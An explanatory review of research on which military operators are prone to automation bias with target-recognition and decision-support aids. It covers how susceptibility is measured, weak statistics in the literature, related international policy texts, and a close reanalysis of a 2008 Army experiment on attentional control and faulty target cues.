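# Individual Differences in Susceptibility to Automation Bias among Military Operators

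## What is automation bias in a targeting crew, and why ask who is prone to it?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid more than its accuracy warrants, and so to repeat its errors. The term comes from psychology and human factors, the study of how people work with machines. In a military targeting crew, the aid is software that points out possible targets or recommends what to do about them. Its users include sensor operators, vehicle crews, analysts and the commanders who approve a strike.

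Some operators accept a wrong recommendation that others catch, and some reject a correct one that others use. Researchers study individual differences to find out whether anything measurable about a person beforehand, such as a test score, an attitude or a career, predicts how that person will respond.

### What the aid supplies and what the operator decides

Aided target recognition (AiTR) software searches sensor imagery, or the ground around a vehicle, and cues the operator to possible targets. A cue might be a box around a warm shape in a thermal image, or a tone or arrow that gives a bearing. The cue does little more than direct attention, so the operator still has to decide whether the shape is a vehicle or a sun-warmed rock, whose vehicle it is, and whether to report it, track it or fire. The operator also has to decide how hard to search the parts of the scene that have no cue.

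A decision-support system recommends an identification or an action, which a person may accept or reject. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) lists military uses that range from pattern detection and the identification of friendly and enemy forces to logistics and the ordering of medical care. The operator must judge the recommendation, which can be harder than answering the original question because it requires some evidence from outside the system. The operator can look at an image if it is on the screen, but if the system has merged many sources into a single line of text, checking may take more time than the operator has.

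### Errors, aversion and calibration

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation or alert. For example, the system labels a friendly aircraft as hostile, and the operator confirms the label even though the wing shape on the screen shows otherwise. An omission error is failing to act because the aid gave no alert. For example, the software draws no box around a launcher under netting at the edge of the image, and the operator moves on without searching that corner.

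The opposite fault, algorithm aversion, is rejecting an algorithm's advice when following it would give better results. Suppose the system correctly identifies a half-hidden vehicle as enemy armour and has a better record than the operator with such vehicles. An operator who sticks to a first impression of "friendly truck" is showing aversion. Kahn and colleagues argue that a person with little automation bias need not be averse to algorithms, which seems right. They also argue that high automation bias rules out high aversion, which seems too strong, because an operator who cannot tell good advice from bad and accepts about half of each will often make both errors.

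Calibration is how closely an operator's reliance on an aid matches the aid's accuracy. A calibrated operator might accept the aid's vehicle identifications in clear daylight, when it does well, and inspect the image closely in haze, when it tends to fail.

A wrong answer that agrees with a wrong aid does not by itself prove bias. Suppose an operator working alone identifies 80 of 100 vehicles correctly, and an aid identifies 90. If the operator always accepts the aid, they will get ten wrong instead of twenty, and all ten will look like commission errors. The operator shows automation bias only if they could have caught some of those ten mistakes by looking, in the time available, and did not look. This complicates any attempt to score susceptibility.

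Better aids do not eliminate automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid whose accuracy was consistently high than with one whose accuracy varied. This is probably because people who use an aid that seldom fails have few chances to learn what a failure looks like.

### False alarms, misses and silence

Overall accuracy also doesn't show which kind of error an aid mostly makes, and this matters a great deal for the experiments on attention and other traits. A false-alarm-prone aid mostly errs by raising alerts where there is no target, while a miss-prone aid mostly errs by failing to announce targets that are there. The same software can be either, because it gives each object a score and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false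 alarms, and raising it does the reverse.

The invented figures below compare two aids over 100 scenes, 20 of which contain a target. Each aid judges 90 scenes correctly and 10 incorrectly.

| | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|
| Targets announced | 18 | 12 |
| Targets missed | 2 | 8 |
| False alerts | 8 | 2 |
| Alerts that are correct | 18 of 26 (69%) | 12 of 14 (86%) |
| Silences that hide a target | 2 of 74 (3%) | 8 of 86 (9%) |

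Compliance with such an aid means acting when it gives an alert, and reliance on its silence means not searching for oneself because it has given none. An operator chooses separately whether to do each. Nearly a third of alerts from the false-alarm-prone aid in the table are false, so the operator should check each one but can fairly safely rely on the aid's silence. With the miss-prone aid, the operator can trust alerts more but has more reason to search when there are none.

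Too much compliance with alerts produces commission errors, and too much reliance on silence produces omission errors. Too little compliance also causes misses, because an operator who has chased several empty alerts may start to ignore them and so lose some of the 18 real targets that the false-alarm-prone aid announced. A trait that protects a person from one of these mistakes may therefore do nothing about another, or may make it worse. Similarly, results from an experiment with a false-alarm-prone aid may not apply to a miss-prone one.

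The right level of compliance also depends on how common targets are. In the table, the false-alarm-prone aid announces 90% of targets and raises a false alert in 10% of empty scenes. If only 10 scenes in 1,000 contain a target, those rates produce 9 correct alerts and 99 false ones, so only one alert in twelve is right. An operator who had learned sensible habits in a simulator full of targets would comply far too readily with the same aid in the field if targets were this rare there.

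### Which characteristics might matter

Researchers have proposed seven personal characteristics as predictors of these errors. Three are abilities:

- Attentional control is the ability to direct, hold and shift attention at will; when the score comes from a questionnaire, the term is "perceived" attentional control, since people are rating themselves.
- Working memory is the capacity to hold information in mind and use it, as when an operator compares a recommendation with features seen a moment ago.
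- Spatial ability is skill at mentally rotating objects and relating viewpoints, which researchers measure with tests.

One is a disposition. Trust propensity is a person's general inclination to trust machines before using a particular one.

The other three belong to a person's acquired background:

- Video-game experience is a history of play, which might train visual search or the handling of several displays at once.
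- Knowledge of AI covers facts about the technology and practice with it; the AI background index of Horowitz and Kahn combines knowledge, familiarity and experience in one score.
- Military experience is training and service, including the habits of checking and obeying that come with them.

What an armed service could do with a positive finding depends on which kind of difference it concerns. Adults' abilities are hard to change much during a training course, so a service that wanted more attentional control in its crews would mainly have to select for it. It can teach its existing crews about AI. Trust propensity falls between the two, since a service could screen for it, but a few weeks of working with a particular aid might also override it.

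A correlation between people's backgrounds and automation bias is only limited evidence that a training course would help, because people who play a lot of video games, learn to program or join the army already differed from others beforehand. Kahn and colleagues, who compared West Point cadets with civilians, concede that they cannot prove training explains the difference they found.

Any of the seven characteristics can also make someone better at the job without affecting automation bias. An operator with strong spatial ability may find more targets whether the aid is working, broken or absent. A characteristic predicts susceptibility only if it changes what happens when the aid is wrong, or whether the operator uses the aid when it is right.

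### Why the question is pressing in 2026

Targeting crews now use such aids in war. The Maven Smart System, a US military system, combines computer vision, machine learning and data from many sources to help identify targets. Kahn and colleagues, drawing on a 2026 account by Manson, write that US Central Command reportedly used it extensively in the war with Iran. By that account, it gave senior commanders information in minutes instead of hours or days, and helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short time. They also report that before 2026, twenty people using Maven in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had needed more than two thousand support staff.

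Figures on speed and staffing suggest why differences between operators deserve attention, though they don't show that any crew over-relied on the system. If twenty people do work that once took two thousand, one person who rarely checks a recommendation affects a much larger share of the targets, and fewer colleagues are there to notice.

The usual safeguard is a person who must approve the decision. Witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Kahn (2025) had similarly argued in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that putting a human in front of a machine does not by itself reduce the risk, and can add to it when the person is under stress. She is more hopeful about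 militaries than about most users of AI, because militaries have unusual control over their people through training, doctrine and testing.

Governments have begun to address automation bias in international texts. A United Nations group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons has worked on elements of a possible agreement under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its provisional draft of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), included a clause under which states should "implement measures to prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". Kahn and colleagues quote a May 2025 draft that instead had "detect, correct or mitigate". Training came under a separate clause about understanding a weapon's capabilities and limitations, which did not mention automation bias. The draft covered weapons that identify, select and engage targets without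 an operator's intervention in those tasks, so it did not apply to a crew that accepts or rejects a decision-support system's advice.

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to its chair's statement in the United Nations' transcript of the *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) lists late cuts to the text, including the references to predictability, reliability and explainability. Automation bias is not on that list, but this is only weak evidence that the clause on it survived. Losing "reliability" is unhelpful in any case, because operators can hardly match their reliance to a system's accuracy if nobody has told them how accurate it is. In November the convention's review conference gave the experts two years to develop an instrument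 and recommend whether it should be binding, but no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States launched in 2023, applies more directly to a targeting crew. Kahn and colleagues counted nearly 60 countries that had endorsed it by October 2024. Under paragraph G, states should train personnel who "use or approve the use of military AI capabilities" to understand what those systems can and cannot do, so they can make "appropriate context-informed judgments" and "mitigate the risk of automation bias".

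Steene and Jenks (2023), one of whom helped develop the Declaration, confirm in their commentary *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* that the Declaration covers decision-support systems as well as weapons, that paragraph G applies to operators and commanders, and that none of it is legally binding. They describe automation bias as over-trusting a machine and thoughtlessly agreeing with its recommendations. This description fits commission errors well but leaves out omission errors, where the machine has made no recommendation to agree with.

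Steene and Jenks also take it as given that people who understand a system's capabilities and limitations will be at less risk of automation bias. This is an empirical claim, and it emphasizes acquired background, which a service can teach. If attention or working memory matters more in determining who misses an aid's mistakes, two operators could finish the same course with the same understanding of the system and still differ widely in how often they accept its errors.

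## How can an operator's susceptibility be measured?

Experimenters infer reliance from the operator's answers, the time they took and whatever they opened on the screen, because they cannot observe it directly. In the usual design, the operator first identifies the target alone, then sees the aid's recommendation and confirms or changes the answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found this answer-first order in 20. Four showed the advice together with the problem, and some papers used both orders.

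Researchers often use the answer-first order because it shows when the operator and the aid disagree. If the operator's first answer and the aid's answer are both "hostile", the final answer doesn't show whether the operator relied on the aid. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines reliance as the probability that a person chooses the aid's answer when it differs from their own.

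### Three operators with the same aid

Suppose an aid labels aircraft as friendly or hostile and is right in 80 of 100 trials. Three operators working alone are each right in 75 trials, and their mistakes are independent of the aid's. Each operator will agree with the aid in 65 trials, with both right in 60 and both wrong in 5. They disagree in the other 35 trials, where the aid is right in 20 and the operator in 15.

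Operator A switches to the aid's answer in every disagreement, and operator B never does. Operator C switches in 18 of the 20 disagreements where the aid is right, and in 3 of the 15 where it is wrong.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 80 | 75 | 90 |
| Switching rate (all 100 trials) | 35% | 0% | 21% |
| Final answers that match the aid's | 100 | 65 | 86 |
| Wrong advice followed, of 15 disagreements | 15 | 0 | 3 |
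| Right advice rejected, of 20 disagreements | 0 | 20 | 2 |

A looks the most biased by switching rate and B the least. But B has the worst score, because refusing all advice protects 15 good answers and misses 20 corrections. C switches fairly often and has the best score by a wide margin.

Operator D also switches 21 times, but at random, 12 times when the aid is right and 9 when it is wrong. D has the same switching rate as C but gets 78 answers right instead of 90. The raw switching rate measures how strongly advice influences a person, which is different from automation bias. Agreement with the aid is an even worse measure, because B ignores the aid completely and still matches it in 65 trials.

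*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a survey experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft as friendly or enemy. The main outcome was switching, meaning whether participants changed their answer after receiving advice. The experiment randomized whether the advice was correct, but the main analysis pooled correct and incorrect advice. A group that switched more may therefore have made more commission errors, accepted more good corrections, or both.

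Researchers also calculate the rate in different ways. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) divides switches by the number of initial disagreements instead of by all trials, which would give A 100% and C 60%. For numerical answers, researchers often use the "weight of advice", which is how far the person moves from the first estimate toward the recommendation, as a fraction of the distance between the two. An operator who counts 10 vehicles, hears 20 from the aid and settles on 13 has a weight of 0.3. According to *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, 0.3 is a typical mean, but a mean can hide a mixture of strategies. A person who ignores seven recommendations and adopts three outright also averages 0.3, but is far more exposed to a single bad error by the aid.

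### Could the operator have checked?

Operator A, who always defers to the aid, is biased only if looking at the image could have caught some of the aid's mistakes. Suppose haze hid every useful feature, so A could not tell good advice from bad. The aid is right in 20 of the 35 disagreements (57%), so A's best policy would be to always switch to its answer, and the best attainable score would be 80. But if a careful look would have settled every disagreement, A could have scored 95, and the same answers would include 15 errors that looking would have prevented.

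An experiment on susceptibility needs trials in which the operator can verify the answer in the time allowed. For this reason, Kahn and colleagues scored only their easier rounds.

The operator's own skill matters too. A weak operator might be right in 60 of 100 trials alone, again independently of the aid. When the two disagree, the aid is right 32 times and the operator 12 times. If this operator cannot check the advice, always deferring raises the score from 60 to 80. For a strong operator who is right in 90 trials, the aid is right in only 8 of 26 disagreements, and always deferring would lower the score from 90 to 80. A researcher who compared their switching rates would call the weak operator more biased, even though deferring was the better choice for that operator.

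Horowitz and Kahn's respondents switched more on harder rounds, and those who had done well in practice switched somewhat less. Both patterns could come from automation bias, but people who knew when they were likely to be wrong would show the same patterns.

Whether an operator should follow the aid also depends on how harmful each mistake would be. A 57% chance that the aid is right justifies switching to its answer when both mistakes are equally harmful, but it doesn't justify accepting the label "hostile" if the next step is to fire. An operator who holds out for stronger evidence may be weighing the harms correctly rather than showing algorithm aversion.

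Guo and colleagues separate two faults that error counts combine: "reliance loss", which comes from following the aid too often or too seldom overall, and "discrimination loss", which comes from following it on the wrong occasions. To measure them, the researcher calculates the score an ideal decision-maker would get with the same number of switches. If every disagreement is checkable, the best possible score is 95, or 94 with 21 switches. C and D each lose one answer through their overall level of reliance. C loses another four by choosing the wrong occasions, and D loses another sixteen.

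Guo and colleagues applied this method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with an aid about as accurate as they were. Bansal's team had suggested that explanations of the aid's answers led people to over-rely on it. Guo's team confirmed that people followed the aid somewhat too often, but found that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from following the aid on the wrong questions.

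The distinction seems useful for studying personal characteristics. Trust propensity probably affects mainly how often a person defers, while attention or spatial ability probably affects which incorrect recommendations the person catches. A study that records only how often people switch may miss the second effect.

### What the other measures show

The most direct measure of commission errors is how often an operator follows wrong advice, but the result depends on which trials are counted. Raees and Papangelis found that 10 of their 22 studies used what they call the traditional view, in which any wrong final answer after wrong advice counts as over-reliance. Under this method, operator B, who never takes advice, is counted as over-relying in 5 of the 20 trials where the aid is wrong, because B and the aid made the same mistake. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) avoids this by counting only trials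 where the person's first answer differed from the aid's, which gives B a score of zero. This leaves fewer usable trials per person, especially for people who tend to make the same mistakes as the aid.

Researchers usually measure algorithm aversion by whether people reject correct advice, but the reason for a rejection is less certain. As Kahn and colleagues acknowledge, a person may keep a first answer because they distrust the algorithm or simply because they are confident in that answer. Researchers can help separate these explanations by giving some people the same advice from a human analyst. If people reject the analyst's advice as often as the algorithm's, the cause is probably not an aversion to algorithms in particular.

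*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) combines both errors into one number by dividing the share of right advice followed by the share of wrong advice followed. Operator C scores 4.5 (90% divided by 20%). A, who always defers, and D, who defers at random, both score 1 because neither distinguishes good advice from bad. B has no score because B never follows any advice. The ratio measures discrimination well, but it doesn't separate constant deference from random deference. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) uses separate scores for following and overriding right and wrong advice, which is safer when a trait might affect only one of the errors.

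Measuring omission errors requires a different task. In the answer-first design, every trial ends with a recommendation, so the operator never encounters a trial in which the aid gives no alert. The researcher has to present scenes without an alert, some of which contain a target.

*Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* scores compliance as the share of the aid's alerts that the screener confirms, and reliance on silence as the share of its "no target" reports that the screener accepts. The second score can mislead because it may differ little between operators who search carefully and those who don't search at all. The miss-prone aid in the earlier table was silent in 86 scenes, 8 of which contained a target. An operator who searched all 86 perfectly would still accept 78 of the silences, or 91%, while one who never searched would accept 100%, only nine points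 more.

Counting missed targets among those eight scenes is more informative, provided the researcher knows how many of the targets similar operators find without an aid. If most people miss a target without an aid, missing it with one is weak evidence that the aid caused the miss.

Checking behaviour is the only one of these measures that provides evidence on every trial, not only the few in which the aid fails. Software can record it by logging whether the operator opened the raw image before accepting a recommendation. But an operator may open the image without examining it, glancing at a box and seeing what its label suggests. More checking is also not always better, since an operator who inspects every frame when the aid is very accurate may run out of time for the doubtful ones.

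Some researchers ask people how they used the AI's suggestions. The questionnaire in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) lets people report that they verified the AI's suggestion, or that they always chose it. People may misremember or want to sound careful, so a log of what they did is better evidence where one exists.

The answer-first order may affect the result, because the operator examines the image before seeing the aid's advice. In aided target recognition, the aid's box is usually already on the image when the operator first sees it. Fogliato and colleagues compared the two orders in a task on predicting whether defendants would be re-arrested, and found no clear difference in accuracy. Guo and colleagues think this conclusion needs reconsidering, because the best attainable scores differed between the two groups. Answer-first experiments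 could plausibly understate automation bias in crews who see the cues and the image at the same time.

### Skill at the task is not resistance to the aid's errors

To separate a trait's effect on skill from its effect on automation bias, the researcher has to compare how much the aid's errors lower accuracy among people who score high and low on the trait. The invented figures below give the percentage of correct identifications.

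| | No aid | Aid right | Aid wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| High spatial ability | 85 | 95 | 75 |
| Low spatial ability | 70 | 80 | 60 |
| High attentional control | 78 | 88 | 74 |
| Low attentional control | 76 | 86 | 56 |

In the "aid wrong" column, people with high spatial ability score 15 points above those with low spatial ability, and the gap for attentional control is 18 points. The spatial gap is just as large without any aid, since a wrong aid lowers both groups' scores by 10 points, so spatial ability predicts only skill. A wrong aid lowers scores by 4 points for people with high attentional control and by 20 for people with low attentional control. This 16-point difference is a trait-by-aid interaction, which is needed to show that a trait predicts susceptibility.

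Interactions between group and aid can be misleading when scores are near the limits of the scale. A group that scores 98% without the aid has little room to improve, so its small gain may make it seem to use the aid less than other groups do.

It is easy to misjudge how well unaided skill predicts an operator's response to an aid. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, studied 140 radiologists who read chest X-rays with and without an AI aid. When they used the same cases to measure both a radiologist's unaided error and the benefit from the aid, weaker radiologists appeared to benefit more, and the relationship was highly significant. It was no longer significant when they used separate cases.

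The reason is regression to the mean. A radiologist who does badly on a case through bad luck will probably do better on it next time, with or without an aid, and the improvement looks like help from the aid. Any experiment that scores skill and benefit on the same trials risks the same false result.

Yu and colleagues also found that years of experience, specialism in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools did not reliably predict who benefited, although individuals differed considerably. The accuracy of the AI's predictions mattered more. The participants were doctors estimating probabilities, so the finding applies only loosely to targeting crews, but it is a good reason not to assume that obvious background facts will predict the effect of an aid.

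### Weak statistics

Many experiments on personal characteristics divide participants at the median score into a "high" and a "low" group. This simplifies graphs but discards information, because someone just below the median is grouped with the lowest scorer and separated from someone just above it. With a normally distributed trait, the split shrinks a correlation by about a fifth, roughly equivalent to discarding a third of the participants. The median also depends on who took part, so an attentional control score that is "low" among university students may be average among recruits, or the reverse.

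Small samples are a more serious problem, partly because each person contributes few relevant trials. In *Adjust for Trust*, participants worked through 30 problems, and one of the aids was right 71% of the time. That aid gave each person about nine wrong recommendations, and fewer remain once the researcher drops those that matched the person's first answer. Suppose every operator has the same 30% chance of following a wrong recommendation and receives ten of them. About nine in ten operators will follow between one and five, so operators with identical susceptibility could easily score 10% and 50%. With an aid that is right 95% of the time, it would take 200 trials to produce ten errors.

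In a simple design with different people in each condition, detecting an interaction takes about four times as many participants as detecting an overall effect of the same size. If the interaction is half as large, which is often more realistic, detecting it takes about sixteen times as many.

A small study that finds no correlation is weak evidence that none exists. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) reports that none of the characteristics it measured before the task, including AI literacy and general trust in AI, correlated significantly with over-reliance, although several correlated with appropriate reliance. The reported figures imply about 50 participants, so a correlation would have to reach about 0.28 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Trust in the chatbot, measured after the task, did correlate with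 over-reliance, at 0.44, but accepting a lot of advice may have led participants to report more trust.

Running many tests also creates a risk of false positives. A study of seven characteristics, two kinds of error and two kinds of aid could involve 28 tests. If none of the characteristics has any effect and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one "significant" result is still about 76%. In a study by Yu and colleagues, experience with AI tools seemed to predict how much the aid helped with one of 15 diagnostic tasks, detecting edema (p = 0.009), but the result did not survive a correction for the number of tests. A single interaction from a small study that measured many traits deserves about the same confidence until someone replicates it.

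### Is susceptibility stable in a person?

All of this assumes that an operator's susceptibility is stable. If operators who follow wrong advice on Monday are no more likely than others to do so on Thursday, a correlation between some trait and Monday's errors has little practical value. An operator's susceptibility could also vary across aids or across tasks, as when someone accepts every vehicle label but questions every route recommendation.

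No published experiment appears to have measured automation bias in the same military operators twice, weeks apart, or followed them from one task or aid to another. Raees and Papangelis find too little work on how reliance develops over time even in civilian research, where 20 of their 22 studies used novices.

The nearest evidence concerns advice from other people. In one 50-person experiment reported in *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, participants who gave more weight to advice on one item tended to do so on the others. Internal consistency was high, at 0.85 where 1 is perfect, but the experiment covered only one session and one kind of task. *Unleashing the BEAST* (2019), which introduces a five-minute test of how far people adjust an estimate after seeing someone else's, also states that people differ consistently in how they use such information. Both studies measure how far people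 move towards advice, so they are relevant to the switching rate. Someone could be consistently easy to sway and still vary a good deal in how well they catch an aid's mistakes.

Questionnaires on complacency often assume that it is a stable trait. In *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, for instance, Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) define the trait as a general tendency across a wide variety of situations. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* suggests instead that over-reliance may develop during the interaction and depend little on what people bring to it. For the reasons above, its evidence is too limited to settle the matter.

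Existing laboratory tasks may also not give stable individual scores. Pennington, Birch-Hurst and colleagues (2025) point out that tests of social cognition produce robust average effects when people respond similarly, but that this similarity makes it hard to distinguish between individuals. An automation-bias task that reliably misleads most participants could have the same defect.

Unstable scores would also hide real relationships. If a trait and true susceptibility correlate at 0.5, but the trait test has a reliability of 0.8 and the susceptibility score a reliability of 0.4, the expected correlation in the data is only about 0.28. A study of 50 people would miss a correlation that small about half the time. Researchers could measure this instability by testing the same people again. *Test-retest reliability of behavioral and computational measures of advice taking under volatility*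 (Karvelis, Hauke and colleagues, 2024) used a two-week interval for a related kind of task. For targeting crews, the second session should use new scenes and ideally a different aid, because operators who remember the original aid's mistakes may do better without having become less susceptible.

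## Does attentional control change which faulty target cues do harm?

In a US Army experiment reported in *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance*, Chen and Terrence (2008) had 24 students work as gunner and robot operator at once, with a target-cueing aid that was often wrong. They found an interaction between self-rated attentional control and the type of error the aid made. They concluded that false-alarm-prone cues did more harm to people who rated their attentional control highly, and that miss-prone cues did more harm to people who rated it low. The data better support the claim about low scorers, but the sample is too small to give either claim much weight.

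### Three experiments on an overloaded gunner

The Army was then planning a vehicle with a commander, a driver and a gunner. The crew would also have an unmanned ground vehicle, but no dedicated operator for it. A workload model suggested that the gunner was the crew member least often overloaded, although the simulated gunner sometimes stopped searching for targets to control the robot. The Army Research Laboratory tested the combined job of gunner and robot operator in three simulator experiments.

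Gunners had no aid in the first experiment. They found fewer targets near their own vehicle when they also had to manage a robot, and they did worst when they had to steer it remotely. However, people who steered the robot found more of the targets around it than people who supervised a semi-autonomous one, according to *Five Things You Should Know About Soldier–Robot Teaming*, the laboratory's 2008 overview by Barnes, Jentsch and colleagues.

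The second experiment added cues that were always right, which raised the gunners' correct identifications from 52% to 84% and improved performance on the robot task. *Effects of tactile cueing on concurrent performance of military and robotics tasks* (*Ergonomics*, 2008) reported that, with the aid, people with lower spatial ability did the robot task as well as those with higher ability. Barnes and colleagues add that people with low attention scores gained more than others.

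The aid announced only hostile targets, however, and participants spotted fewer civilians when it was on. Chen and Terrence think the cues let participants switch more efficiently between the two jobs, so they spent less time looking at the gunner's screen. This suggests that even a perfect aid can reduce a gunner's own searching.

### An aid that was wrong 40% of the time

The third experiment tested this with 20 men and 4 women from the University of Central Florida, aged 18 to 34. After about two and a half hours of training, they completed three 15-minute scenarios. In each scenario, a simulated vehicle followed a 4.3-kilometre route past 10 hostile targets and 10 civilians. Participants rotated the gunner's view with a joystick, fired on the hostile targets and reported the civilians aloud.

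At a second screen, they used the robot to look for targets elsewhere. In one scenario, they only watched its video. In another, the robot drove itself, but they also examined still images and reported what they found. In the third, they steered it with a joystick. Throughout, a synthetic voice asked a question every 33 seconds, such as where the enemy was in relation to the robot, or whether a radio call sign was on a list they had to remember.

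The aid signalled the direction of a hostile target by vibrating one of eight devices around the participant's waist while showing an icon at one of eight positions around a diagram of the vehicle. Twelve participants had an aid prone to false alarms, and twelve had one prone to misses.

| In each scenario | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 10 | 2 |
| False alerts | 8 | 0 |
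| Hostile targets missed | 0 | 8 |
| Correct silences | 2 | 10 |

Each aid was therefore right in 12 of 20 events, or 60%. An operator who checked every alert and nothing else could find all ten hostile targets with the false-alarm-prone aid, but only two with the miss-prone one.

Before training, participants completed Derryberry and Reed's Attentional Control Survey. The printed form has 20 statements about skills such as concentrating in a noisy room, switching quickly between tasks and following two conversations. People rate each statement on a four-point scale from "almost never" to "always". Chen and Terrence divided the participants into 12 high scorers and 12 low scorers.

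### Who found the hostile targets?

The technical report's appendix gives the percentage of hostile targets that each group found. The last row averages the three scenarios.

| Robot task | False-alarm-prone aid, low scorers (5 people) | False-alarm-prone aid, high scorers (7) | Miss-prone aid, low scorers (7) | Miss-prone aid, high scorers (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching video | 82 | 74 | 60 | 62 |
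| Supervising the robot | 66 | 47 | 49 | 60 |
| Steering the robot | 72 | 59 | 40 | 64 |
| Average | 73 | 60 | 50 | 62 |

Low scorers did much better with the false-alarm-prone aid than with the miss-prone one (73% against 50%). High scorers did about equally well with both (60% and 62%), so on these figures false alarms did not harm them more than misses did.

Chen and Terrence still report a crossover, with an interaction of F(1,16) = 7.358, because their analysis also took spatial ability into account. They divided the 24 people into eight groups, and the published statistics are consistent with a test that weighted every group equally, regardless of size. The table below shows those groups, again averaged over the three scenarios.

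| | False-alarm-prone aid, low scorers | False-alarm-prone aid, high scorers | Miss-prone aid, low scorers | Miss-prone aid, high scorers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low spatial ability | 66 (4 people) | 38 (2) | 48 (2) | 57 (4) |
| High spatial ability | 100 (1) | 69 (5) | 50 (5) | 83 (1) |
| Average with equal weights | 83 | 53 | 49 | 70 |

With equal weights, high scorers found 53% of hostile targets with the false-alarm-prone aid and 70% with the miss-prone one, so the crossover appears.

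Adjusting for spatial ability is defensible because it affected how many targets people found and differed between the groups. Among high scorers on attentional control, five of the seven with the false-alarm-prone aid had high spatial ability, compared with one of the five with the miss-prone aid. High scorers also did worse with the false-alarm-prone aid than with the miss-prone aid at both levels of spatial ability.

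But the adjustment gives two participants a lot of influence. One found every hostile target in all three scenarios and counts as much in the equal-weight average as the other four low scorers with the same aid combined. The 83% in the last column comes entirely from the second participant.

The strength of the evidence therefore depends on the analysis. The published test gives a p-value of about 0.015. Without the division by spatial ability, the same data show an interaction of about 25 percentage points, which is not significant (p ≈ 0.16). With the division, the interaction is about 51 points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 11 to 90, so the true effect could be modest or very large.

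Results on the other tasks followed the same pattern but were weaker. On the robot task, low scorers did better with the false-alarm-prone aid and high scorers with the miss-prone one (F(1,16) = 4.801, p about 0.04). For civilians, the technical report lists F(1,16) = 3.602 as significant at the 5% level, which seems to be a mistake, since significance would require about 4.49. The spoken questions showed the same trend, but it was not significant. With a Bonferroni correction for the four outcomes, even the result for hostile targets narrowly misses significance.

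### From the scores to an explanation

Chen and Terrence explain the crossover by how well people think they can multitask. A confident multitasker with the false-alarm-prone aid checks its alerts and often finds nothing, because 8 of every 18 are false. This person comes to distrust the alerts, stops acting on them and misses real targets. With the miss-prone aid, the same confidence helps, because the person keeps searching when the aid gives no alert.

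A poor multitasker relies on the aid instead. This works well when the aid is prone to false alarms, because it still flags every hostile target, but badly when the aid is prone to misses, because the person assumes that no alert means no target.

The experiment measured only some of these steps. It recorded how many hostile targets people found. The false-alarm-prone aid announced every hostile target, so high scorers must have missed some that it had announced. The published results do not show whether they ignored those alerts, turned too late, or looked in the right direction but failed to see the target. Non-compliance is therefore a plausible inference.

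With the miss-prone aid, both high and low scorers searched for targets themselves, since both groups found more than the two targets it announced. High scorers found far more, and low scorers found about five of the ten hostile targets, at least three of which the aid had missed. Low scorers may have searched less than high scorers, or less well.

Chen and Terrence used the number of civilians found as a rough measure of how much participants looked at the gunner's screen, because the aid never announced civilians and the study did not track eye movements. Participants who scored low on attentional control found about as many civilians with either aid, while high scorers found more with the miss-prone one. This fits the idea that high scorers searched harder when they knew the aid missed targets, although the interaction was not significant.

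The explanation fits less well for false alarms. A confident gunner who has stopped relying on the alerts should search independently and notice many civilians. Yet high scorers found fewer civilians with the false-alarm-prone aid than with the miss-prone one, and they also did worse on the robot task. The explanation gives a reason for ignoring the alerts but does not account for where the attention went instead.

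Barnes and colleagues attribute the difference to trust, arguing that high scorers trusted the aid too little and failed to use it, while low scorers trusted it too much and failed to check it. But when Chen and Terrence asked participants to rate their trust in the aid, high and low scorers did not differ significantly. With 24 participants, this is weak evidence that trust was equal, but it leaves the trust explanation without direct support.

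Self-confidence is another possible explanation. Chen and Terrence cite Lee and Moray, who found that operators tended to take manual control when their self-confidence exceeded their trust in the automation. Chen and Terrence did not measure participants' confidence in their own gunnery, so this explanation is also untested.

Chen and Terrence also suggest that low scorers relied on the aid more as the work became harder. With the miss-prone aid, low scorers' detection fell from 60% while watching video to 40% while steering the robot, whereas high scorers stayed between 60% and 64%. Across the whole sample, workload ratings rose from 61 to 78 between the same two tasks. Chen and Terrence acknowledge that the difference between high and low scorers was not significant among these 12 people. Detection would also have fallen in the same way if low scorers were simply too busy to search.

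### Could ordinary skill explain the result?

A gunner with the miss-prone aid had to find eight of the ten hostile targets without help. If low scorers are worse at searching while doing other tasks, they would find fewer targets with this aid even if they never took the lack of a cue to mean that no target was there.

The second experiment makes this fairly plausible. Without the aid, people with low attention scores did worse than others, and they gained more from reliable cues. In the third experiment, low scorers with the miss-prone aid found about 50% of hostile targets, close to the 52% the laboratory reports for gunners without an aid. Over-reliance on the aid's silence should have pushed them below their own unaided level, but that level is unknown because the experiment had no unaided condition.

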